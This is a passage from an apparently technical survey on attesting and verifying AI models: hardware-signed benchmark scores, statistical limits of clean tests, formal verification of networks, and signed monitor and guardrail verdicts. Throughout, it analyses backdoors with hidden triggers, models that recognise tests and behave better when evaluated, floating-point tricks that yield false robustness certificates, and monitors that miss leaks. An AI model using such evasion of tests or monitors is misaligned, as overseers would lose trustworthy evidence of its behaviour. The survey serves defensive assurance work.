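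SGX suits small models that run on a CPU. PAL\*M applies the same approach to language models, using an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Its evidence covers the model, the test set, the score and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The evidence also includes the graphics processor's own attestation, so a verifier can reject a run that used an ordinary graphics processor.

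Chantasantitam and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With the questions in memory, producing the evidence took 0.9% to 2.5% of the total time. With the questions on disk, it took 7.7% to 11.2%, because the multiset hash takes about 2.3 milliseconds for each of some 28,000 records. That adds about a minute to an exam that otherwise takes 8 to 13 minutes. In the worst case, Llama's run went from 7.8 minutes to 8.8. On a translation test of 3,003 sentences, which takes two to four hours, producing the evidence never took more than 0.5% of the time. Again, the baseline is a machine that already runs TDX.

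The verifier has to trust Intel, NVIDIA and the software inside the virtual machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a formal model of the messages for attacks. That formal model treats the virtual machine and the graphics processor as one trusted unit, and does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or side channels, which leak secrets through timing or power use.

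In both of these systems the party with the model also runs the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, add an independent auditor whom the vendor does not trust. The auditor fears that a vendor who sees the test will train on it, and the vendor fears that an auditor who sees the weights will copy them. Their protocol hides each party's files from the other:

1. The TEE starts, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation that covers its image and the public key.
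2. The vendor and the auditor each check this attestation. The vendor then encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test program and data.
3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the signing.
4. Only a single overall result comes out. The TEE publishes it with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test, in a public log.

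The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, rounded to 4 bits per weight, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processor. It ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The enclave handled 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an ordinary graphics processor running the full-precision model handled 202. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, about 48 times as much. Most of this 48-fold increase comes from the missing graphics processor, since the enclave's processor type still cost $2.61 without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as fivefold once the protocol runs on graphics processors with TEE support.

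| System | Hardware | Largest model tested | Cost of a signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Intel SGX | 14.7 million parameters | At most 0.35% over the same job in SGX |
| PAL\*M | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | 8 billion parameters | 0.1% to 11.2% of total time, on a machine already running TDX |
| Attestable Audits | AWS Nitro Enclaves | 8 billion parameters, 4-bit | About 48 times the price per token of an ordinary graphics processor |

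The percentages and the factor of 48 have different baselines, so the table does not show that the auditor's protocol has an inherently high overhead. The auditor does add another party to trust. The test stays secret, so an outsider who reads the public log sees a score on a test that only the auditor and perhaps a regulator have read. Everyone also has to trust AWS, which makes the hardware and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which maker to trust. This also adds risk, because a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the weights and the test.

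### Testing the version that will run

Attestable Audits can also produce evidence that a rounded model came from a particular original. This evidence is meant to let the rounded model's score stand in for the original's. PAL\*M can sign a similar statement about rounding or fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, this increased the rounding time from 774 seconds to 813.

Such evidence shows which model a file was derived from, and a relying party should be cautious about inferring more from it. Schnabl and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of the model scored 57.5% on the exam questions it answered in a usable form, and a 4-bit version scored 56.2%. These averages are close, but the two versions could still disagree on a particular range of inputs, as with the rounded payment model. Testing the exact file that will go into service is safer, and the hash makes this easy to require.

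### The same claim with a zero-knowledge proof

A vendor could avoid the need for trusted hardware by providing a zero-knowledge proof, which is cryptographic evidence that a computation produced a stated result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the secret inputs, here the model's weights. The verifier then relies on mathematical assumptions rather than on Intel or NVIDIA.

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan cites about 13 minutes for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one response from a language model. At that rate, proving the responses to 1,000 test prompts one after another would take nine days. By contrast, PAL\*M processed about 28,000 exam records with Llama in under nine minutes. The models and machines differ, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible correction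 closes the gap. Proofs of training are slower still. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for a single iteration on VGG11, an image network that is tiny by current standards.

Proof systems are getting faster, and the overhead may already be tolerable for a small classifier. Duddu and colleagues note that their format could carry such proofs alongside hardware evidence, so a vendor might use proofs for the small parts of a system and hardware for the large ones. Both methods give the verifier a test score, and the harder question is how much weight to give it.

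### What a clean test allows

Suppose the guardrail makes no mistakes on 1,000 test messages drawn at random and independently from the messages it will see in use. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^1000, so the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. At any higher failure rate, more than 95% of such sets of 1,000 tests would include at least one failure. For n tests without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n.

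| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this permits at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The guardrail may be much better than the bound, since a perfect one would also pass. But a relying party who wants protection has to plan for the bound, which is as many as 3,000 leaked messages a day even though the guardrail got a perfect test score.

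More tests help, but the work grows in proportion. The median summary in the Attestable Audits experiment was 38 tokens long. At that length and the measured speeds, three million answers would take about two years on one enclave and about a week on one graphics processor. An operator can divide the work among many machines, but somebody also has to write three million test items and know the right answer to each. The items also have to be independent, because a thousand messages made by changing the names in ten templates are closer to ten tests than to a thousand.

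A buyer worried about attackers would learn almost nothing from the toxicity benchmark score in the same experiment, even with a sound hardware signature. The enclave's model gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts, or 2.4%, and by the same kind of calculation the true rate could be as high as 3.9%. Only 1.78% of the benchmark's prompts, or about nine in 500, are jailbreak attempts, meaning prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Even if the model had refused all nine, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate against jailbreaks would have been 28%.

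### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose someone has trained the guardrail to let through any message that contains a particular eight-digit invoice number. There are 100 million such numbers. If every test message contains a random one, 1,000 tests have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the trigger, and a million tests have a 1% chance. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 300 million tests. Eight digits is a short trigger, and each extra digit multiplies the number of tests needed by ten.

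The statistical bound still holds, since on random messages the backdoor causes a failure only once in 100 million. In a year of honest traffic it might fire a few times at most. But someone who knows the number triggers it on the first attempt. A failure rate is an average over some distribution of inputs, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs from that distribution.

Testers who know something about where to look can do better than random sampling. They can search for inputs that change the model's decision, or try phrases that earlier attackers used. These methods find carelessly made backdoors and many ordinary weaknesses. They can't be relied on against a careful opponent, who can use a digital signature to hide a backdoor so that nobody without the key can find even one trigger.

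### When the test differs from the use

The calculation for the clean run assumed that test messages come from the same source as real ones, which is rarely true. For example, the test may be in English while the customers write in Polish, or it may date from before the company launched a new product.

If no kind of message is more than k times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the failure rate in the test. With k = 5, the bound of 0.3% becomes 1.5%. But if some kind of message appears in use and never appeared in the test, no value of k meets this condition, so this method gives no bound.

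An operator can reduce the mismatch by sampling the test from recent real messages and repeating it every month or so. A TEE makes this easier because customers' messages can go into the test without the auditor or the vendor reading them. Signing adds so little overhead that it doesn't limit how often the test can be repeated.

Test scores also depend on the settings around the model. In the enclave, Llama scored 51.4% on the exam. Leaving out the answers that the scoring program couldn't parse raised this to 57.4%. The full-precision version on the graphics processor scored 58.9%, and Schnabl and colleagues quote a published figure of 66.7% for Llama when the prompt includes five worked examples. Signed scores are comparable only if the scoring rule, rounding and prompt all match, so the evidence should also cover the prompt and the generation settings.

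### A bad choice of test

A test may also measure the wrong thing, have errors in its answer key, or be so easy that every model passes. Checking the signature doesn't reveal these flaws, because a hash identifies a test regardless of its quality.

Duddu and colleagues' remedy is a certificate from an organisation trusted to judge datasets. That organisation plays much the same role as Sadeghi and Stüble's authority, but has less to judge. The authority in 2004 had to judge every configuration, whereas the certifier judges one dataset, which the hardware then applies to any number of models. The certifier can still be wrong, but outsiders can dispute its judgement if the test is public.

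A vendor can train the model on a published test. A secret test prevents this but also prevents the argument. A sensible compromise would be to publish the auditor's method for writing questions, with some retired examples, and keep the current questions secret. Attestable Audits would support this without changing the protocol.

A vendor can also repeat a test and show the buyer only the best result. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 random messages without a failure. If the vendor can run the test 20 times, with a fresh sample each time, the chance of at least one clean run is 64%. All 20 results would carry genuine signatures. Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss this cherry-picking for single answers, and propose that the verifier publish challenges that expire. For test scores, the buyer could go further and fix the sample in advance, or demand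 a record of every attempt. The enclave in Attestable Audits already publishes an attestation when it starts, before anyone has loaded a model. If the log required a result for every start, an abandoned run would leave a visible gap.

### When a model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that a model responds to a test message as it would to the same message in use. But a model could detect signs that it is being tested and respond differently. Schnabl and colleagues list models that intentionally underperform during evaluations among the problems that audits face. Underperformance matters when a test is meant to reveal a dangerous ability. For a guardrail, the concern is instead that the model will perform better in the test than in use.

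Test prompts are often easy to recognise. The exam prompt in Attestable Audits ends with an instruction in capital letters to answer only with A, B, C or D. Few customers write like that, and a program of a few lines could tell such prompts from real ones. A dishonest vendor could train a model to make this distinction, and a model might also learn it from training that rewarded good behaviour mainly on prompts of this kind. Comparing hashes would not detect either case, because the weights are the same in the test and in use.

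Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test messages and never fails on those. If it fails on the rest at a rate f, the measured failure rate is (1 − r)f. A clean run on 1,000 messages puts (1 − r)f below 0.3%, and therefore f below 0.3%/(1 − r). If the model recognises nine test messages in ten, the bound on f is 3%, which allows up to 30,000 failures a day at a million daily requests. If it recognises 99 in 100, the bound is 30%. If it recognises them all, the test result has no bearing on how the model behaves in use.

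The best response is to make the test hard for the guardrail to recognise. The auditor can send real messages through the same channel as live traffic, with the same standing instructions, and mix test messages into live traffic where that is safe. The auditor can also train a separate classifier to distinguish test messages from live ones. If the classifier succeeds, the test needs more work. Failure is mildly reassuring, though the guardrail may still detect a difference that the classifier missed.

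This works fairly well for a guardrail, which sees one message at a time and returns a yes or a no. It is harder for an agent that reads mail and takes actions over several hours. The auditor then has to simulate an inbox, a file store and the people who write back, while ensuring that no customer list actually leaves the company during the test. The simulation must differ from real use in at least that respect, and the agent could learn to recognise any difference that shows up in what it reads.

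## Can a network's behaviour be proved in advance?

A test covers only a sample of inputs, so it can miss a rare trigger. Formal verification tries to prove a claim about every input in a region at once. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of such a claim:

for every x in X, f(x) is not in S

Here f is the network, X is a region of inputs and S is a set of unacceptable outputs. For the bank's loan classifier, X could be every application that differs from a given one by less than a dollar, and S could be the opposite decision. A proof would rule out a backdoor triggered by such small changes to that application, even if nobody knew the backdoor key.

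### A network small enough to check by hand

Take the network

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2)

where ReLU(t) equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The claim to prove is that y is never more than 1.5.

Interval arithmetic tracks the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU gives at most 1. The second also gives at most 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The two terms can't both reach 1, because the first does so only when x2 is 0 and the second only when x2 is 1, but interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each term separately.

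Splitting the region into two cases gives the exact answer:

- If x1 is at least x2, the first ReLU passes its input through, so y = (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1, which is at most 1.
- If x1 is less than x2, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = x2, which is also at most 1.

The true maximum is therefore 1, and the claim holds. In the first case, the x2 terms have to cancel before a bound is computed, because separate intervals for the two terms would still add up to 2. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes zonotopes, which represent several quantities in terms of shared unknowns so that common parts can cancel.

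A third method replaces the ReLU with a straight line above it. For t between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2, so y is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. This proves the claim without any split, but it cannot prove that y is at most 1.4. The best current tools compute linear bounds and split only where the bounds are too loose.

### Why the cost grows

Any ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative within the region may have to be split into two cases. With n such ReLUs there are up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 when n is 300. Tools avoid checking most of these cases individually because a small region fixes the sign of many ReLU inputs, and because a bound that takes little compute often settles many cases at once.

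A tool can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of x2 into k equal slices and uses interval arithmetic on each, the bound on y becomes 1 + 1/k. Two slices are enough to prove that y is at most 1.5, but proving that it is at most 1.01 takes 100. With five inputs, cutting each range into 100 slices would give ten billion boxes, and a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs.

The problem is NP-hard, as Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. For large networks, engineers usually settle for tools that are sound but incomplete, which means they never report a false claim as proved but may return "unknown" for a true one, as interval arithmetic did above.

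### From collision avoidance to current tools

Katz and colleagues' 2017 tool, Reluplex, became known for its use on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers about the aircraft's situation and scores five possible advisories. It has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. A requirement might be that the network never advises holding course when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

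*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 standard queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Some of the gain presumably comes from hardware, since all three tools used a graphics processor.

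Every tool in the competition gets the same files and runs on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The table gives its results on six of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per query | Proved / refuted / unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
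| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | Restrictions on the turn advisory | 116 s | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class | 20 s | 418 / 662 / 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in range, or moves the right way, as sensor readings change | About 6 min on average | 45 / 17 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100 picture classifier | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the class | 100 s | 127 / 33 / 40 |
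| VGGNet16 picture classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't alter the class | 20 min on average | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value don't alter the class | 100 s | 123 / 0 / 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every query on a network with 138 million parameters but only 62% of those on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply inputs together and use other operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformer benchmark uses networks with a reduced number of layers to keep it manageable. It also excludes pictures that simple methods could settle, so 62% understates how the tool would do on ordinary pictures.

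Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. The benchmark can't confirm the extra 77 proofs, because its builders had filtered out nearly all the false claims that would show whether a tool reports proofs incorrectly. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

Engineers can train a network so that its behaviour is easier to prove, but this usually makes it less accurate. One of the competition's classifiers, trained in this way to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, classifies 57% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove the classifier both correct and robust on only 35% of pictures, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

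*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that some networks can't be proved robust, however good the tools become. A backdoored network has no robustness proof for any region that includes the change that activates the backdoor. If an efficient tool could often prove robustness for networks of the same type without a backdoor, it could distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the paper's theorem rules out. A buyer therefore can't count on a proof even when the network has no backdoor. To make a proof possible, the vendor has to choose a type of network and a training method that permit one.

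### Binding a proof to the measured weights

Verification tools are large programs that contain bugs. In the competition's main track, NeuralSAT came fourth but returned 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even the winner returned one. Vibecheck, which came second, returned none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A relying party might still hesitate to include any of these tools in its trusted computing base.

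It can avoid doing so if the tool writes out its proof and a much smaller program checks it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes such proofs for the tool Marabou. Each proof is a tree of case splits in which every final case leads to a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is plainly false. In the small network above, suppose y is more than 1.5. In the first case y = x1 and x1 ≤ 1, so 1.5 < 1, which is false. The second case is the same with x2. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right.

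A relying party that holds the weights can run the checker itself and add the file's hash to its list of accepted values. Attestation then shows whether a machine loaded that file. This restores the audit step that made attestation of the router informative, but only for the proved property.

If the vendor keeps the weights secret, the checker could run inside a TEE. As with test scores, the hardware would sign the checker's verdict together with hashes of the weights, the description of the network's layers and the property. Relying on the old proof after any fine-tuning or rounding would be a mistake. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes the same mistake in an AI agent that helps with a passport form. The agent checks the draft, the user edits a field, and the old "ready" result stays in the agent's context.

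Written-out proofs are often extremely large. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) shortened them by 37% to 82% in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, but this added 7% to 20% to the running time. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the tool also needs much more memory to write out proofs and has to switch off some of its optimisations. The competition does not yet require proofs, and Ladner and colleagues list them as a longer-term goal.

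The checker also has to be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language that lets them prove properties of the checker itself.

### The wrong property

A proof can be correct and still cover a property that doesn't protect anyone. In the FIDO login example, a vendor could prove that small pixel changes to the owner's picture never alter the match. The website's operator needs to know that strangers don't match, and nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures of strangers.

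The sentence filter in the competition has a similar problem. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network classifies the list. For each known sentence, the benchmark's builders generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contains the rewordings' lists. The proof covers every point in the box, including points that no sentence produces, but a new rewording's list may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

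For controllers, the requirement often concerns the physical world, so the proof has to include a model of it. One benchmark for verifying whether a controller keeps a small drone stable represents the drone's motion with another neural network trained to approximate it. If the real drone moves differently, the proof may not apply.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verification tools assume exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The exact answer is 1, but single precision gives 0 because it can't represent 2^24 + 1. Changing the order to 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 even in single precision.

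An attacker can build a sum like this into a network and use its result as a switch. The network then behaves well in exact arithmetic and badly on a machine with a particular precision or order of operations. Every tool Szász and colleagues tested failed to bound the outputs of such networks correctly.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier whose code has a formal proof of correctness. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the gap between two class scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the winning class leads every other class by more than L × ε, no input within distance ε of the original can change the decision. For example, if L = 2 and ε = 0.3, a lead of 0.7 is enough because it exceeds 0.6.

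Murray took a classifier of handwritten digits, added a million to every value in its last hidden layer, and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But near one million, single-precision numbers are about 0.06 apart, so adding a million to 0.02 and subtracting it again gives 0. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier issued robustness certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images. A search found that 24 of those certificates were false. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the same method produced at least 370 false certificates.

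Without tampering, Murray found no false certificate for a test picture at the usual distances, and only contrived ones at distances below about two millionths. Rounding is therefore a small risk if the vendor is honest but a serious one if not. Murray's certifier allows for rounding and rejects all the false certificates the search found. It works on small networks without convolutions or attention, and assumes that the machine follows standard floating-point rules.

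Attestation can identify the processor, numerical libraries and precision in use, so a proof could be specific to them. But the order of additions on a parallel processor may still vary, so the proof would have to cover every order that can occur.

### The code that runs the network

The proof is about a mathematical function, so it applies to the server only if the server's code computes that function. The proof also may not apply if the program that resizes a picture or scales a sensor reading before the network receives it does something the proof didn't assume.

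Graphics processors run the arithmetic in small hand-tuned programs called GPU kernels, which are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write proofs that a GPU kernel computes the same function as a simpler reference version, and a separate proof checker confirms each proof. Of ten GPU kernels taken from widely used software for serving language models, nine passed and the tenth had a data race, in which one thread can overwrite data that another is still using. Tests can miss such a bug because it depends on timing.

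These proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they do not solve the rounding problem. They cover only individual GPU kernels, so a server that runs the correct kernels in the wrong order would still compute the wrong function.

### Proving one property of a secret adapter

A vendor can sometimes build a network so that a narrow property is easy to prove. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) does this for adapters. Suppose a company runs a public language model with a monitor that reads part of the model's internal state. An outside publisher sells the company an adapter but wants to keep some of the adapter's weights secret. The company fears that the adapter reacts to signals in the unmonitored part of that state.

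In this setting, the monitor computes Mx from the internal state x, where M is a public matrix. The adapter adds BAx, where A selects what the adapter reads from the state and B turns this into an output. The publisher builds A as CM for some matrix C. Any signal the monitor can't detect has Mx = 0, so Ax = CMx = 0 and the adapter can't react to it.

For example, suppose the state is two numbers and the monitor reads only the first, so M = [1 0]. An adapter with A = [2 0] satisfies the rule with C = 2, but one with A = [2 1] does not, because it gives 5 for the state (0, 5) while the monitor reads 0.

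The publisher commits to A cryptographically, which fixes A without revealing it, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that A = CM. B is not secret. Producing a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds, and checking it took at most 0.35 seconds. This takes little computation because the proof covers a single matrix equation and does not follow an input through the whole model. When the company loads the adapter, a guard confirms that the file matches the commitment.

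The guarantee is narrow. A harmful adapter can pass if it works through signals that the monitor sees but doesn't flag, and the proof doesn't limit what the base model does with hidden signals. Dahlem and Vieira also don't cover a compromised server that loads a different file. Attestation could cover that case if the measured software includes the guard.

### Where proofs are practical

Proofs are now practical for components that have frozen weights, few inputs or small input regions, and a requirement that can be written as inequalities. Small controllers and estimators that read a handful of sensors fit best. For image classifiers, an operator can prove that specified small changes to a particular image won't change its classification, but has to repeat the proof for each new image. If a model can't be verified, an operator can put a small verified monitor around it.

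Results for language models are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next word when the numbers that represent its input change very slightly. For changes within one small distance, the method certified 54% of 50 samples. The method relies on a safety factor, and the experiment produced some unsound certificates until this factor was increased, which lowered the share to 40%. Changes this small will rarely produce the numbers for any other text, so even a sound certificate gives little assurance about a reworded message.

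Better methods may overcome the problem of size. Murray cites recent work that applies Lipschitz certification to models with billions of parameters. But a useful guarantee for a chatbot or an agent that reads email would have to cover every message it might receive. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^4701 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Each token the model generates also becomes part of its input, so a proof about a whole answer has to cover every way the answer could develop.

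Defining the requirement is the harder problem. To prove that a guardrail never lets customer data out, someone would have to define exactly which of its inputs contain customer data. The definition could easily cover a list of account numbers, but it would be hard to cover every paraphrase that identifies a customer. If someone could write a complete definition as a short program, the company could run that program instead of the guardrail.

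## Can an operator prove which model and filter produced an answer?

Test scores and proofs apply to one particular weights file, but a customer who reaches a model over the internet sees only its answers and what the provider says about them. Large models are expensive to run, so providers have an incentive to substitute cheaper ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider can bill for a model with 405 billion parameters and answer with one of 70 billion, or with a copy whose weights have been rounded. A provider can also leave out a filter that it advertises.

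Some services seem to serve a different model from the one they advertise. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer the same models as the official ones. The auditors found 17 such services used across 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints they tested failed a check of the model's identity.

### Names and fingerprints

Commercial interfaces identify a model by name, but the name only routes a request to a service. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so users couldn't tell from it which version they had.

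OpenAI also offers dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and a finer identifier called `system_fingerprint`, which, according to its documentation, identifies the configuration that served a request. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether an auditor could rely on this identifier. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared on only 18.8% of its answers. The name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

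A change in OpenAI's fingerprint does not necessarily mean the weights changed, because different hardware or serving software could also change it. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the value depends on, so customers can't tell whether a change matters. Even if the fingerprint stayed constant, they would have to trust the provider, since nothing ties it to the machine that ran the model.

Customers can also try to recognise a model from its answers. The weakest method is to ask the model to identify itself. When Cai and colleagues gave three other models a standing instruction to say they were Llama, the models mostly did. Questions about size or rounding got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. Earlier work had trained classifiers to tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Cai and colleagues used the same method to separate original models from copies with rounded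 weights, and accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. A statistical comparison of many answers did better on large models, but on smaller ones it detected rounding in fewer than a fifth of trials.

A provider can also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest mixing public probes, which anyone can repeat, with secret ones that change over time. This needs no help from the provider and should reveal many unannounced changes, but they concede that it can't prove which model is running if the provider is determined to hide a change.

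### One signed statement for one answer

Attestation can tie an answer to a model if a measured program does the tying. The program runs in a TEE and hashes the weights as it loads them. When a request arrives, it runs the model, computes

d = Hash(model's digest, request, answer, nonce)

and puts d in the field for supplied data. The hardware signs d together with the program's measurement. The customer knows the request, the answer and the nonce, and has the model's published digest, so they can recompute d and compare.

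The model's digest and the program's measurement serve the same purpose here as in a signed test score, but the signed statement also includes the request and the answer. Otherwise, the operator could attach a genuine answer to a different question or edit the answer afterwards.

Guan's protocol makes a similar link without special hardware. The provider uses its own key to sign hashes of the request and the answer. If the answer arrives in pieces, the protocol adds each piece to a running hash, much as software extends a TPM register, so the customer can detect a missing or reordered piece. The customer can also detect a reseller that alters messages in transit. But Guan states that the protocol does not prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt added by the provider, so a provider that substitutes a cheaper model can still produce a valid signature.

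A service that advertises confidential inference may not offer this evidence either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists the customer's ability to check the running software as an optional requirement. Without that ability, the service may still keep the customer's data private, but the customer has to trust the model owner's claim that it does.

An operator also has to decide how much to measure. If the 223 fingerprints reflect real differences between servers, a verifier checking evidence that covers every detail would have to accept hundreds of different values. Covering only the weights, the standing instructions and the serving program would be more practical, but the verifier would miss changes elsewhere. The statement could also cover the bill if a measured program counted the tokens and signed the total. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes auditing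 providers by verifiable computation rather than attestation, points out that overstated token counts leave no trace in the output.

### The Trusted Model Environment

An answer often passes through several models, and the operator needs separate evidence for each one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that lets people ask questions about one another's private data. In one example, Alice holds a patient's notes, and Bob wants to know whether the symptoms fit stable angina. Bob should get the answer without seeing the sensitive details in the notes.

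Three language models run inside the TEE. The main model answers Bob's question, a monitor checks the answer for sensitive details, and a paraphraser rewrites any answer that the monitor flags. The TEE signs a statement for each step. If h is a hash and every signature also covers the verifier's nonce, the statements are

s1 = Sign(h(weights))

s2 = Sign(h(notes))

s3 = Sign(h(system prompt, s2, s1, answer))

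s4 = Sign(h(monitor, s3, verdict))

s5 = Sign(h(paraphraser, s3, rewritten answer))

| Statement | What a verifier may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| s1, model | The TEE held weights with this digest | How the model behaves |
| s2, input | The TEE received notes with this hash | Whether the notes are true or complete |
| s3, inference | This model produced this answer from those notes under this system prompt | Whether the answer is right |
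| s4, verdict | This monitor gave this verdict on this answer | Whether the verdict is right |
| s5, rewrite | This paraphraser produced this text from the answer | Whether the sensitive details are gone |

Because s4 contains s3, the operator can't attach a harmless answer's clean verdict to a harmful answer. The verifier also has to check that the released text is either an original answer with a clean verdict or the rewritten version of a flagged one.

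Duddu and He say s2 shows that the computation used the committed notes, but strictly this follows only once s3 refers to s2. Bob can't hash notes he has never seen, so he compares the hash with one Alice published, and he must still trust that Alice submitted the real notes. Duddu and He also write that the hashes reveal nothing about private values, which is reasonable for a page of notes but wrong for a short value. If the private input is one of 14 diagnoses, anyone can hash all 14 and find the match. Adding a secret random string before hashing prevents this, and Duddu and He mention doing so when they combine several people's statements under one signature.

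Signing added little to the running time in the question-answering experiment, which used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100. Hashing the weights took about a minute at start-up. After that, measurement and hardware signing added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. Having the hardware certify a signing key inside the TEE once, and using that key for each answer, reduced this overhead by a factor of about 24. The monitor took 8.6 seconds per answer, compared with 1.9 to 3.2 seconds for the main model, and each rewrite took another 29.4 seconds.

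The monitor also missed some leaks. Duddu and He tested it on three tasks, with three main models for each, and it caught between 75% and 98% of the answers that leaked something. In the worst case it missed 13 of 52, and each of those 13 answers would have carried a correctly signed verdict that it was clean.

Training the main model against leaks also helped. Under attack, the unprotected models leaked sensitive details in 49% to 100% of answers, compared with 4% or less when both the training and the filter were used. These figures probably understate the leakage, because Duddu and He counted only details that an automatic detector had already marked as sensitive. They call the result a lower bound. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as the monitor and as the judge of disguised leaks, so the judge may have missed the same leaks as the monitor.

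### Proof-of-Guardrail

The Trusted Model Environment keeps every model inside the TEE. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) set out to prove only that a particular public guardrail ran before an answer went out. They consider a developer who offers an agent as an online service, such as a Telegram bot, and advertises a guardrail. The developer might misconfigure the guardrail by accident, or deliberately skip or weaken it. Users can't check, because the agent's prompts and design are trade secrets.

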